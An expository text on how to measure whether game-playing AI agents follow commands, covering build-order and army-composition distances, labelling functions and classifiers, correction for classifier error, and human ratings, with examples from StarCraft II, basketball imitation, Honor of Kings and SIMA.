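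The new training clearly made exact execution possible where the old reward had not. But execution precision is stricter than edit distance. An agent can swap two items near the start, build everything else as ordered, and still get no credit for the last item, so the zeros do not show that the older agents were far from the ordered builds. The new training also rewards exactly what this measure counts. By definition, the chance of completing the whole build is the product of the precisions of all its items, so 0.80 for the last item does not mean that the agent completes the build in 80% of games. With 20 items at 0.95 each, the chance would be 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

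The more recent *TacticCraft* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has no such measurement. It attaches small networks to DI-Star, an existing *StarCraft II* agent whose own network is left unchanged. The command is a list of nine numbers that weights different tactics. The published training objective only penalizes departures from the original agent's action probabilities, and added networks that ignored the command would keep that penalty at zero. The evaluation reports win rates and two case studies. Against a strong built-in opponent, the win rate fell from 81–89% early in training to 14–18% late in training.

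Ma and colleagues suggest that the win rate fell because the agent was specialising in particular tactics at the expense of general strength, but it would also have fallen if the agent was simply getting worse. The case studies do not show which explanation is right. In one, the agent was given a command for an economy with three bases and built an unusually large number of defensive structures, and it is unclear whether that carries out the command. The TacticCraft team had already used language models to label human build orders by tactic. Labelling the agent's own games the same way would have shown whether the requested tactics became more common as the win rate fell.

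### Distance between armies

For a command that specifies an army mix, the natural comparison is between shares. If the order asks for a share pᵢ of unit type i and the agent produces a share qᵢ, one composition distance is

d(p, q) = √( Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² ).

If an agent is told to produce half Marines and half Siege Tanks but produces 80% Marines and 20% tanks, the distance between the ordered and executed builds is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42.

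Justesen, González Duque and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations*, used a distance of this kind to test a policy that takes an army mix as its command. They took 7,777 human games by players of Terran, the third faction, against Zerg, and calculated the share of each of 15 army unit types in each game. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each game's 15 shares to a point on a plane. A clustering program found 62 groups of nearby points. The network takes a pair of coordinates on this plane as its command and chooses what to produce next, while a simple scripted bot places the buildings and moves the troops.

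The test used the centres of four clusters as commands. Told to play cluster 10, the policy typically built fast vehicles (Hellions and Cyclones). For cluster 11 it built only Marines, the basic infantry, and for cluster 30 many Marines with Siege Tanks. For cluster 32 it built mixed armies with fewer Marines and more Widow Mines. For comparison, Justesen and colleagues trained one network on all the games with no command input, and four more on the games of a single cluster each. Every policy played 100 games against the easy built-in opponent:

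| Policy | Distance to 10 | Distance to 11 | Distance to 30 | Distance to 32 | Wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command input | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 41 |
| Told cluster 10 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 27 |
| Told cluster 11 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 76 |
| Told cluster 30 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 47 |
| Told cluster 32 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 16 |
| Trained only on 10 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 3 |
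| Trained only on 11 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Trained only on 30 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 18 |
| Trained only on 32 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0 |

Under all four commands, the policy landed closer to its target than to any other cluster centre, and Justesen and colleagues conclude that the command successfully controls the policy. The evidence is good for cluster 11, where the policy landed 0.05 from its target and at least 0.53 from every other centre, and won 76 games. The evidence is weak for cluster 30, where the policy landed 0.29 from its target and 0.31 from cluster 11. Those two centres are about 0.52 apart, so the policy ended up roughly halfway between the army it was told to build and cluster 11's army of Marines. The paper's results also contradict its statement that each single-cluster policy came closest to its own cluster, because the policy trained on cluster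 30 came closer to cluster 11.

The distance to the target also depends on how close the agent would have been without the command. The network without a command input was only 0.22 from cluster 11, but 0.75 from cluster 32. Compared with that network, the policy told to play cluster 32 was 0.39 closer to its target, and the policy told to play cluster 11 was 0.17 closer. The command for cluster 32 may therefore have changed the army more than any of the other three, even though its policy ended farthest from its target.

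Composition distance compares the share of each unit type and ignores army size, so an army of one Marine counts as 100% Marines. The policy trained only on cluster 11 had the best distance in the table, 0.00, but it rarely won (7 games) and built an average of only 18.8 Marines per game. The policy told to play cluster 11 averaged 81.4 Marines but scored 0.05 because it also built a few other units. Studies that use composition distance should also report the number of units built.

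### What averaging and projection hide

Justesen and colleagues averaged the army composition over the 100 games, found the human game whose composition was most similar to that average, and measured the distance from that game's point on the plane to each centre. They did not measure the distance for each game separately.

Averaging first can make a disobedient agent look perfect. Suppose the order is half Marines and half Siege Tanks, and an agent builds only Marines in 50 games and only tanks in the other 50. Its average army matches the order exactly, at a distance of 0, although every single game is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 away. In general, if x is the composition in one game and c the ordered composition,

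‖mean(x) − c‖ ≤ mean(‖x − c‖),

so the distance of the average is never larger than the average of the distances, and it can be much smaller. The unit counts suggest that this matters here. Told to play cluster 30, the policy built 41.6 Marines per game with a spread of 36.4, and 4.1 Siege Tanks with a spread of 7.8. Some games must have been very different from others. Those spreads could come from long and short games with the same mix, or from games with quite different mixes, and the published averages cannot distinguish between the two.

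Placing the agent on the plane at the position of the nearest human game adds its own error. If the agent's average army is unlike any in the 7,777 games, the measured distance is that of the most similar human game, which could be smaller or larger than the agent's own distance.

The plane leaves out most of the composition. The 15 shares add up to 1, so 14 of them can vary freely, and two coordinates can capture only two of those 14 directions. Two armies that differ only in the other 12 share the same point, so the distance between them is zero. For example, if neither coordinate changes when one rare unit type replaces another, an agent can ignore that part of an order without increasing the measured distance. Justesen and colleagues do not report how much of the variation their two coordinates retain. In early experiments with a single coordinate, they noticed that neighbouring points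 could represent very different armies. They chose two because a plane is easy to draw and quick to search for a good command, which are reasonable considerations when designing a command. To check whether the agent obeyed, an evaluator can use all 15 shares, which the game records already contain.

Some of the remaining distance may have causes other than the network. Justesen and colleagues point out that the maps and opponents in the test differed from those in the human games, and describe the scripted bot as very simplistic, with several flaws. For example, the bot can't build the Siege Tanks the network orders if it has already lost its factory.

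### Orders submitted and units finished

All these distances need a list of what the agent built, but a log can count something as built when the agent chooses it, when the program submits the order to the game, when construction starts, or when the building or unit is finished. An order can fail at any stage. An agent that submits an order, cancels it and submits it again has two entries in a log of orders but only one building.

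The choice of event can change the order of the buildings. Suppose an agent starts a building at 3:00 that takes 60 seconds and another at 3:20 that takes 30 seconds. The second finishes at 3:50 and the first at 4:00. If the command lists buildings in starting order, comparing it with the order in which they finished gives an edit distance of 2, even though the agent followed the command exactly.

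*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a *StarCraft II* system that combines two general AI models. GPT-6 Astra writes a plan roughly once a minute of game time, and a much faster model, JEV, picks each action from a list the program provides. The paper states explicitly that its production counts are "orders, not completed units" and that its times are times of submission. In the four games that the combined system won, it ordered research on the Warp Gate upgrade between 2:42 and 2:52. The log first shows the research as complete about a minute and a half later, between 4:18 and 4:24.

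In one of those games, the plan at 1:34 called for a second base (a building called a Nexus) at around 19 workers. JEV submitted the order at 2:57, with 22 workers, and the new Nexus appeared in the log at 3:05, still under construction. The agent already had 20 workers at 2:31, so by the plan's worker count the order came at least 26 seconds late. An edit distance would count no error because it ignores timing. The order would fail a rule that required exactly 19 workers but pass one that allowed a margin of three.

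The order was late because a Nexus costs 400 minerals, and the system submitted it as soon as it had saved that much. When the plan calls for a new base, the program forces JEV to save by removing less important purchases from the list until there are enough minerals. The result therefore measures the whole system rather than JEV alone. The *Brood War* bot was similar, because its hand-written rules guaranteed that it attempted the chosen build. An earlier version of the system without the planner or this saving rule never expanded in a 20-minute game. It never held more than 335 minerals when it had to choose, so a new Nexus was never on its list. If someone had ordered that version to expand, its failure to do so would have appeared in a log of its buildings but not as a refusal in a log of its choices.

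The same caution applies to army composition. The combined system ordered no Sentries, a Protoss support unit, in any of its four wins, but the program never offered them. It offered Immortals, a heavy ground unit, 34 times, and JEV chose them 26 times. Ma and colleagues published both counts for each unit type, so readers can tell which units the model passed over and which it could not have picked.

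A finished building does not prove that the agent carried out the strategy. The version without the planner built a Stargate and completed upgrades for aircraft weapons and armour, but it ordered no combat aircraft during the game.

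## Labelling functions and classifiers that name the strategy played

An evaluator can record a game, have a program name the strategy it shows, and check whether that name matches the command, instead of comparing a build with an order item by item. The name can depend on anything in the record, including what the troops did, so this method can detect a case like the Stargate that never produced an aircraft. The program may be a labelling function (a short set of handwritten rules) or a classifier (a model trained on examples to tell the strategies apart).

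### Style-consistency

Zhan, Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency*, turned labelling functions into a score. A labelling function λ takes a record of play τ and returns a label. One of theirs sorts records by how far the player ended up from the starting point:

λ(τ) = 1 if ‖s_end − s_start‖ > c, and 0 otherwise,

where s is the player's position and c is a threshold. A player who runs in a full circle gets a 0, however long the circle is. Unlike a pass-or-fail rule for a single command, a function that covers several strategies also tells the evaluator what a disobedient agent did instead.

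The style-consistency loss is

E[ L(λ(τ), y) ], with y drawn from p(y) and τ from π(· | y).

The loss compares each command y, drawn from p(y), with the label λ(τ) given to the record τ of the policy's play under that command, and averages the result. If L is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the loss is the expected share of mismatches, and one minus the loss is the success rate, where success means λ(τ) = y. This rate depends on how often each command comes up under p(y).

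Zhan and colleagues tested this on about 520,000 recorded movements of professional basketball players, each eight seconds long. Five labelling functions measured speed, displacement, final distance from a fixed place such as the basket, direction and curvature, and thresholds split each measure into three classes of roughly equal size. A second test used Cheetah, a running robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with two classes per measure. Guessing would therefore score about 33% in basketball and 50% with Cheetah. The table compares networks that learned by imitation with the command as an extra input with networks that also had the style-consistency loss in training. Each figure is the median of five training runs:

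| Label | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball: speed | 83% | 95% |
| Basketball: displacement | 72% | 96% |
| Basketball: final distance | 82% | 97% |
| Basketball: direction | 77% | 97% |
| Basketball: curvature | 61% | 81% |
| Cheetah: speed | 59% | 79% |
| Cheetah: torso height | 63% | 80% |
| Cheetah: back-foot height | 68% | 80% |
| Cheetah: front-foot height | 68% | 77% |

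The basketball networks used their commands much of the time even without the loss. The evidence is weaker for Cheetah, where the network without the loss beat guessing by only nine points on speed.

A stricter score counts a record only if it matches every label in the command. The network trained with the loss matched all five labels in 55% of records, against 21% for the network without it. Independent labels would put those rates at about 89% and 73% per label, but these labels are related, because a player who gets far from the starting point in eight seconds must have moved fast. With four classes per label, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Some may be impossible, which is a reason to draw commands in proportion to how often they occur in the recordings.

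Some training runs also scored well below the medians. With the loss, the basketball score for speed ranged from 34% to 97% over the five runs, and its mean of 72% was below the 83% mean without the loss. The score for the 1,024 combinations ranged from 11% to 77%. The method usually helps, but anyone who plans to use one trained network needs that network's score.

### The exact function and its learned approximation

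A labelling function with a threshold is hard to train on because a small change in the player's path usually leaves the label unchanged, so the label provides no signal about which changes would bring the path closer to the command. Zhan and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the label from the record. Its output changes smoothly, so they used it in place of the exact function during training.

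The scores above come from the exact function. Scoring with the second network would have given an agent credit for learning to produce movements that the network mislabels. The approximation was worst for curvature, with a prediction loss of 0.28 against 0.02 to 0.05 for the other basketball labels, and curvature also had the lowest score. A poor approximation may have limited what the policy learned, but it can't be the only limit, because the prediction loss for Cheetah's speed was 0.03 and the policy still scored only 79%.

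Zhan and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in the labelling functions used for training. They added noise that changed between 20% and 30% of the basketball labels, trained policies on the noisy labels, and scored the policies with the noise-free functions. The scores fell by 12% to 21% relative to training on clean labels.

### Labels for each moment of play

A single label for a whole game can hide a change of strategy halfway through. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier, 2026) instead labels every time step from a short window around it. For an agent that draws circles, one function averages the change in heading over 11 steps. It returns "straight" if the average is below 0.1 radians per step in either direction, and otherwise "left" or "right". The score is the share of time steps that carry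 the label the agent was told to follow.

They tested several agents trained on recordings, including one that received no command:

| Agent | Cheetah | Humanoid, starts standing | Humanoid, starts lying down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 30.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Imitation, labelled with the current style | 51.2% | 89.1% | 47.1% |
| Imitation, labelled with styles from later in the recording | 58.0% | 99.6% | 33.2% |
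| Petitbois and colleagues' method | 78.0% | 99.6% | 83.5% |

If every time step has exactly one of K labels, the shares of the K labels add up to 1, so an agent that ignores its command averages 1/K over the K commands, whatever it does. This explains the first row. The standing humanoid has two labels, and each measure for the humanoid that starts lying down has three. The third agent's 33.2% in the lying-down test is about what an agent that ignored its commands would score, although an agent that responded with the wrong styles could get the same average. The time an agent needs to reach a style also lowers its score. For example, a humanoid that starts on the ground has to get up before it can run.

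The average of 1/K can hide large differences between commands. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning*, reported each class separately for the same basketball data. A policy without commands ended at a middle distance from the basket in 42.7% of records and far from it in 19.4%. Their command-following policy scored 92.7% and 89.8% for those two classes. These scores are similar, but the first is 50 points above the uncommanded policy and the second is 70 points above it.

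### Classifiers that recover the command

A classifier can also learn to guess the command from the agent's behaviour. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, used this idea to train simulated robots without any task. A program draws a code z at the start of each episode, the agent acts with z as an input, and a classifier q estimates z from each state the agent visits. The agent's reward is

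r = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

With four equally likely codes, p(z) is 0.25. If the classifier gives the true code a probability of 0.9, the agent's reward is log(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.28, and if the classifier does no better than chance, the reward is 0. The agent's reward and the classifier's accuracy therefore both rise when each code leads to recognisable states. Trained with this reward, a simulated Cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over.

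The same idea works as a test of a finished agent. An evaluator trains a new classifier on records of the agent's play, each labelled with the command in force, and measures its accuracy on other records. If the evaluator chose the commands at random and the classifier sees only the behaviour, accuracy reliably above chance shows that the agent behaves differently under different commands. Accuracy is much weaker evidence when the commands aren't random, because a classifier could infer the command from the state of the game if, for example, a strategist issues DEFEND mainly when the agent is losing.

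High classifier accuracy does not prove that the behaviour fits the meaning of the command. If an agent defends when told ATTACK and attacks when told DEFEND, the classifier can still reach 100%, while a labelling function would give the agent 0%. A trivial difference in behaviour can also be enough for high accuracy, such as a worker standing in the left corner under one command and the right corner under the other. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable, and they reward random action within each skill to push the skills further apart. That makes the skills more varied, but it can't ensure that each code produces the intended behaviour.

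The basketball study has some evidence of this gap. Zhan and colleagues trained one comparison network with an extra objective that made the label easier to recover from the movement. It scored 86% for speed and 74% for displacement, only slightly better than the 83% and 72% without that objective. Training against the label itself gave 95% and 96%.

A classifier can have low accuracy even when the agent follows its commands. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes skills that take clearly different paths to the same final state. Similarly, two build orders can produce the same army. A classifier given only the final army can't tell them apart, even if the agent followed both exactly.

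### Playstyle metrics

Labelling functions and classifiers need a list of strategies. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2021) compares two sets of games without such a list. A neural network sorts game screens into a limited number of discrete states, so that similar situations count as the same. The program then finds the states that occur in both sets, measures how much the players' actions differ in each, and averages these differences to get a distance. A distance of zero means both players acted alike in every situation they shared.

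An evaluator could check whether an agent followed a command by measuring the distance from its games to reference games of the ordered strategy and of each alternative. The ordered strategy should be the closest. But the distance depends only on states that appear in both sets of games, and it is undefined if there are none. This is a serious limitation in strategy games, where a player who builds aircraft and one who builds ground troops soon face different situations, so the distance could end up comparing only their openings.

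A follow-up, *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (2024), also accounts for how much the two sets of states overlap. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a policy as expressing a style when its distance from the target style is at most a tolerance ε. Anyone using this definition still has to choose ε, for example by measuring the distance between two groups of human games played with the same strategy and setting ε to about that distance.

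### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows how often each command led to each label. In this invented example, an agent plays 1,000 games under each of three commands: RUSH (attack early with a few soldiers), EXPAND (build extra bases) and AIR (build aircraft).

| Command | Labelled rush | Labelled expand | Labelled air |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUSH | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| EXPAND | 100 | 850 | 50 |
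| AIR | 100 | 600 | 300 |

The diagonal contains the games whose label matches the command, 1,950 of 3,000 (65%). Each row gives the match rate for one command, and AIR's 30% is far below the others. Most of the other AIR games were labelled "expand". Each column shows how well a label predicts the command. Of the 1,600 games labelled "expand", only 850 (53%) had that command. Large numbers off the diagonal can also show that the agent responds to its commands. If nearly all RUSH games were labelled "expand" and nearly all EXPAND games "rush", the agent would be responding strongly to both commands but with their meanings swapped.

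This matrix can't separate the agent's errors from the classifier's. The agent may have expanded when told to build aircraft, or the classifier may mistake air strategies for expansion because both begin with a strong economy. To find out, the evaluator needs a second matrix that compares the classifier with people who have watched the games. For rushes, it might look like this:

| People's verdict | Classifier: rush | Classifier: other |
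|---|---|---|
| Rush | 90 | 10 |
| Other | 15 | 85 |

The classifier's sensitivity, the share of real rushes it recognises, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of other games it labels as something other than a rush, is 0.85.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

With these two rates, an evaluator can correct the observed 0.80 for RUSH. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard method, which comes from disease testing. Let θ be the true share of rushes, p the observed share, α the sensitivity and β the specificity. The classifier's "rush" labels come from real rushes that it recognised and from other games that it mislabelled, so

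p = αθ + (1 − β)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + β − 1) / (α + β − 1).

For RUSH, this is (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.65/0.75 ≈ 0.87, so the agent rushed in about 867 of its 1,000 games. The classifier recognised 780 of those and mislabelled 20 of the remaining 133 as rushes, giving the observed 800.

The correction can also lower a score. An agent that never rushed would still get an observed rate of 0.15 from mislabelled games. With these error rates, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 0.60 and too low when it is above. An observed rate of 0.95 would give a corrected rate of 1.07, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. If α + β = 1, the classifier is equally likely to label a game "rush" whether or not the agent rushed, so no correction is possible.

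The 0.87 is based on 1,000 games, but it is less certain than a sample of that size would normally make it, because the error rates come from only 200 checked games. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and gives a confidence interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. For the 0.87, the 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.96. Checking ten times as many games would roughly halve its width, while having the agent play ten times as many would narrow it only slightly.

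It also matters which games people check. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the sensitivity, because most of the agent's games are rushes. By Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb, 200 checked games would best be divided into about 153 rushes and 47 others, rather than 100 of each. With more than two strategies, the evaluator can correct all the rates at once with the inverse of the full matrix of classifier errors.

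A labelling function may need the same correction because its rule may not match what people mean by "rush", even though it applies that rule without error.

### Why error rates from human games may not carry over

Many human games already have labels, so they can be used to measure the classifier's errors, provided its error rates are the same on the agent's games. It must be as likely to recognise an agent's rush as a human one, and as likely to mislabel other games when the agent plays them as when people do. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the strategy is more common in one set than in the other, so people could rush in 20% of games and the agent in 87%.

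The second condition can fail even if the classifier has the same error rate on human and agent games of each type. Suppose 80% of the human games that were not rushes were expansions and 20% were attacks with workers, and the classifier mislabelled 5% of the expansions and 55% of the worker attacks as rushes. This gives the 15% error rate above. If all of the agent's failures to rush are attacks with workers, the specificity for its games is only 0.45, and the corrected rate is 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71 instead of 0.87.

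Agents can also play quite unlike people. *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (2021) compared behaviour profiles in a fighting game and found that those of computer-controlled characters had an average similarity of 0.88 with one another, but only 0.46 with those of human players. The comparison covered one game and one type of computer opponent, so the gap could be smaller for agents that learned by imitating people.

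Some misreadings are specific to agents. In *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS*, Yu Xia, Gow and Lucas (2025) recorded games by 13 bots and used a program to group the openings by similarity. Most groups made sense, but the program put some bots that had crashed with a bot that does nothing. A classifier that made the same mistake might count an agent that crashed after the command DEFEND as obedient. Another group contained bots that had lost to an early attack by workers before their own style could show. The program also grouped some games by mayari, one of the strongest bots, with those of bots that act at random. In those games, mayari's choice of which worker would build the barracks had disrupted the other worker's path to the resources, and the other worker seemed to move back and forth.

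A classifier's error rates can also differ between two agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this for language models that grade answers. The paper scored each grader by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, and the interval excluded the true value. The risk is greatest for poor classifiers, because the correction divides by this score, and a small denominator magnifies any mistake in the error rates. An evaluator who compares two game agents should therefore have people check some of each agent's games under every command that matters.

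## Asking people whether the agent did what it was told

Some commands, such as "play aggressively", are so hard to capture in a rule that people have to judge whether the agent followed them. A program could count attacks, but an aggressive player may also stop the opponent from expanding, or accept a fight that a cautious player would avoid. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), which introduced Google DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA, gives "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot" and "see if you can jump over this chasm" as two more examples. In commercial games, even a simple order may need a human judge, because the evaluator usually can't read the game's internal state.

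People can recognise aggressive play without a definition of it, but their judgments depend on who they are, what they know about the game and how the evaluator words the question.

### Choosing the judges

The player who gave a command knows best what it meant. If they say "take the northern base" and there are two, only they know which one they had in mind. But the player is busy playing, may not see what the agent does on the other side of the map, and may judge the agent more kindly after a win. An outsider with a recording can rewatch the important moments and has less at stake, but has to guess what an unclear command meant.

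In *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 12 players tried a *StarCraft II* assistant that takes spoken instructions. The players rated how helpful it was, and the research team rated, from 1 to 5, how well it followed instructions. The researchers may have been generous in rating their own system. Their scale also runs from a complete failure to understand the instruction to perfect understanding with matching adjustments, so it is unclear how to score an assistant that understands an instruction perfectly but carries it out badly.

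Commanders may also be swayed by what the agent tells them. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for the board game *Risk* that turns a player's strategy into steps, each with a stated intention and a rule such as "Place 5 troops on Territory A". In the paper's user study, participants reported that this made the system more transparent and better aligned with their strategies. Some of that perceived alignment could come from reading sensible intentions rather than from the moves. Comparing the participants' ratings with those of people who saw only the moves could help separate the two effects.

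Another choice is whether to judge live play or recordings. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) points out that people behave differently from one another and change their behaviour in response to the agent, so live ratings can drift over time. It proposes starting instead from recorded interactions between two people. Each agent takes over at the same set point in a recording, so all agents face the same situations, and raters later mark each continuation as a success or a failure.

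This removes the live commander, who might have reacted to what the agent did. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) suggests that this may make little difference for simple instructions. It collected 27,895 rated episodes of people interacting live with four agents in a simulated house. The success rates were close to those from a purely observational test and ranked the agents in the same order. The paper also suggests that live play can differ because the person may move out of the agent's way.

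### Hiding the command and forcing a choice

Raters who know that the command was ATTACK will look for attacks, and may count a skirmish that the opponent started. To avoid this, the evaluator can hide the command and ask raters to pick it from a list. Their answers form a confusion matrix. If four commands are used equally often and the agent ignores them, raters will average no more than 25% correct. This method works best with a short list of clearly different commands. It also needs a "none of these" option, since raters would otherwise have to assign a command to an agent that did nothing recognisable.

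Some studies instead ask people to choose between systems. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) had 24 regular players of the shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite* compare AI companions that take spoken-style orders, companions controlled through a command wheel, random human teammates, and playing alone. Players picked the best mode in six respects, and the companions that take spoken-style orders did especially well on how accurately they carried out commands. These choices rank the modes but don't show how often any of them obeyed, because the most accurate could still fail half its orders. Playing alone couldn't win this category because there is nobody to command. The evaluator also can't hide the mode from players, who know whether they are talking or using a wheel.

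A count of individual commands is more informative. *What Can I Do for You* (2026), a study of AI companions in virtual reality games, separately counted the spoken commands that the companion executed correctly, executed wrongly or failed to pick up. Players tried four modes, and the order can matter because people get better at a game or tire of it. The study therefore used four orders, so that each mode came once in each position and directly followed each of the others exactly once.

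### Agreement between raters

If two raters often disagree about the same recording, at least one of them is wrong or the command is ambiguous. The share of recordings on which they agree can be misleading, because raters who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. In this invented example, two raters watch 100 recordings each of two agents told to play aggressively, and judge whether the agent did:

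| Agent | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 84% | 79% | 0.24 |
| Second | 42 | 8 | 8 | 42 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

For the first agent, each rater says "yes" 88 times. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" in 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of cases and "no" in 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, a total of 78.9% before rounding. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters used. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

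κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.24.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low kappa for the first agent doesn't make its success rate useless, since both raters put it at 88%, but they disagree about which games were failures. At least one rater said "no" to 20 recordings, but both said "no" to only 4. This disagreement matters a great deal to someone who wants to find out why the agent disobeys.

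*VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, provides a real example of the correction. A language model and human annotators judged whether 1,045 image descriptions were accurate. They agreed on 92.8%, with a kappa of 0.86, which implies that chance agreement was about 50%. If both had approved 90% of the descriptions, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 92.8% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.60.

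Evaluators often use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two raters or the scale has several levels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can weight a difference of three levels more heavily than a difference of one.

Using more raters also reduces errors. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. Adding raters helps much less when the command is ambiguous, because several raters may misread it in the same way.

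### The *Honor of Kings* study

Gao and colleagues counted how often agents responded to commands and also asked the players who gave the commands to rate the agents. In *Honor of Kings*, a player gives a command by dragging a signal button to a spot on a small map. Each agent then selects one of the available commands, which may be its own or a teammate's, and follows it for 20 seconds. Agents receive the spot the player chose but not the requested event, so an agent completes a command just by going there.

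The study compared three types of agent. The ignoring agent followed only its own commands, the random agent picked a command at random, and the selecting agent used a network to pick the command it estimated to be most valuable. Thirty experienced players took part, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each person played with all three types, and Gao and colleagues did not tell them which type was on their team. Most teams had one person and four agents, though players from the top 1% also played on teams with two or three people. The opponents were always ignoring agents. Agents could communicate with people but not with one another.

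The selecting agent responded to 73% of commands from top players and 61% of those from ordinary players (the top 30% group). Top players responded to 75% of one another's commands, so the agent was about as responsive to them as a strong human teammate. The paper does not define exactly what counts as a response. If it means that the agent selected the command, the agent will have reached the right place less often, because the network that executes commands completed 82% of them in a separate test without people. At that rate, the agent would have reached the right place for about 60% of top players' commands (0.73 × 0.82) and about 50% of ordinary players'.

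After each game, players rated whether their teammates responded reasonably to their commands. The scale ran from 1 ("No response, or totally unreasonable") to 5 ("Response, and perfect"). They also gave an overall rating from 1 to 5. The win rates here are for teams with one person:

| Players and measure | Ignoring agent | Random agent | Selecting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: response to commands | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
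| Ordinary: overall | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary: games won | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| Top: response to commands | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Top: overall | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Top: games won | 42% | 28% | 54% |

Ordinary players rated the random agent as more responsive than the ignoring one (2.7 against 2.3) but liked it far less overall (1.3 against 2.7). Top players did the same. So players could apparently recognise that a teammate was responding to them even when they thought it was terrible. If their overall opinion had determined every answer, the random agent would have scored lower on both questions.

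However, the difference in responsiveness is fairly small. If we count each of the 15 ordinary players only once and use the published variances, their gap of 0.4 is about two standard errors (the typical size of chance variation in such a difference), and the top players' gap of 0.3 is about one and a half. This estimate is cautious because it ignores the extra precision from having the same people rate both agents. The overall gap of 1.4 is much too large to be due to chance.

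Gao and colleagues conclude that players want agents to respond but care more about winning. The study encouraged players to care about winning by telling them to win as often as possible and paying them $5 per game plus another $2 for a win. People who command an agent for fun might be more forgiving of one that does what they say but loses.

The wording of the first question makes its answers hard to interpret. A score of 2 means "Little response, or mostly unreasonable", so it fits both an agent that ignores nearly every command and one that reacts to every command foolishly. A player could also give a high score to an agent that sensibly declined a bad order. The selecting agent responded to 12 percentage points more of the top players' commands than of the ordinary players', yet the two groups gave it almost the same rating, 4.1 and 4.0. They may have used the scale differently, but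 the ratings don't simply reflect the share of commands obeyed. Asking "Did your teammates do what you asked?" and "Was that a good decision?" separately would distinguish obedience from judgment.

The ignoring agent never acted on a player's command, so on responsiveness alone it should have scored 1, but it averaged 2.3 and 2.2. Its own plans probably matched the players' commands some of the time, and players could not tell these coincidences from responses. The selecting agent's 4.0 is therefore better compared with 2.3 than with 1.

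### SIMA with and without instructions

SIMA follows instructions in ordinary language in several 3D games, using the screen as input and controlling the keyboard and mouse. For tasks without an automatic test, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* used human judges who had played the game in question for at least 16 hours, and typically five of them judged each recording. They had to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. This rule makes accidental successes less likely, but it also fails players who follow the instruction after an unnecessary step, as some people did when they opened the starship menu before recharging a mining beam.

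The paper warns that an agent can sometimes guess its task from its surroundings. If it finds a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, it may cut the carrot without reading the instruction. To measure this effect, the researchers trained another agent that never received any language. On a set of tasks in the space exploration game *No Man's Sky*, SIMA succeeded in 34%, the agent without language in 11% and experienced human players in 60%. The judges did not know when they were watching human players.

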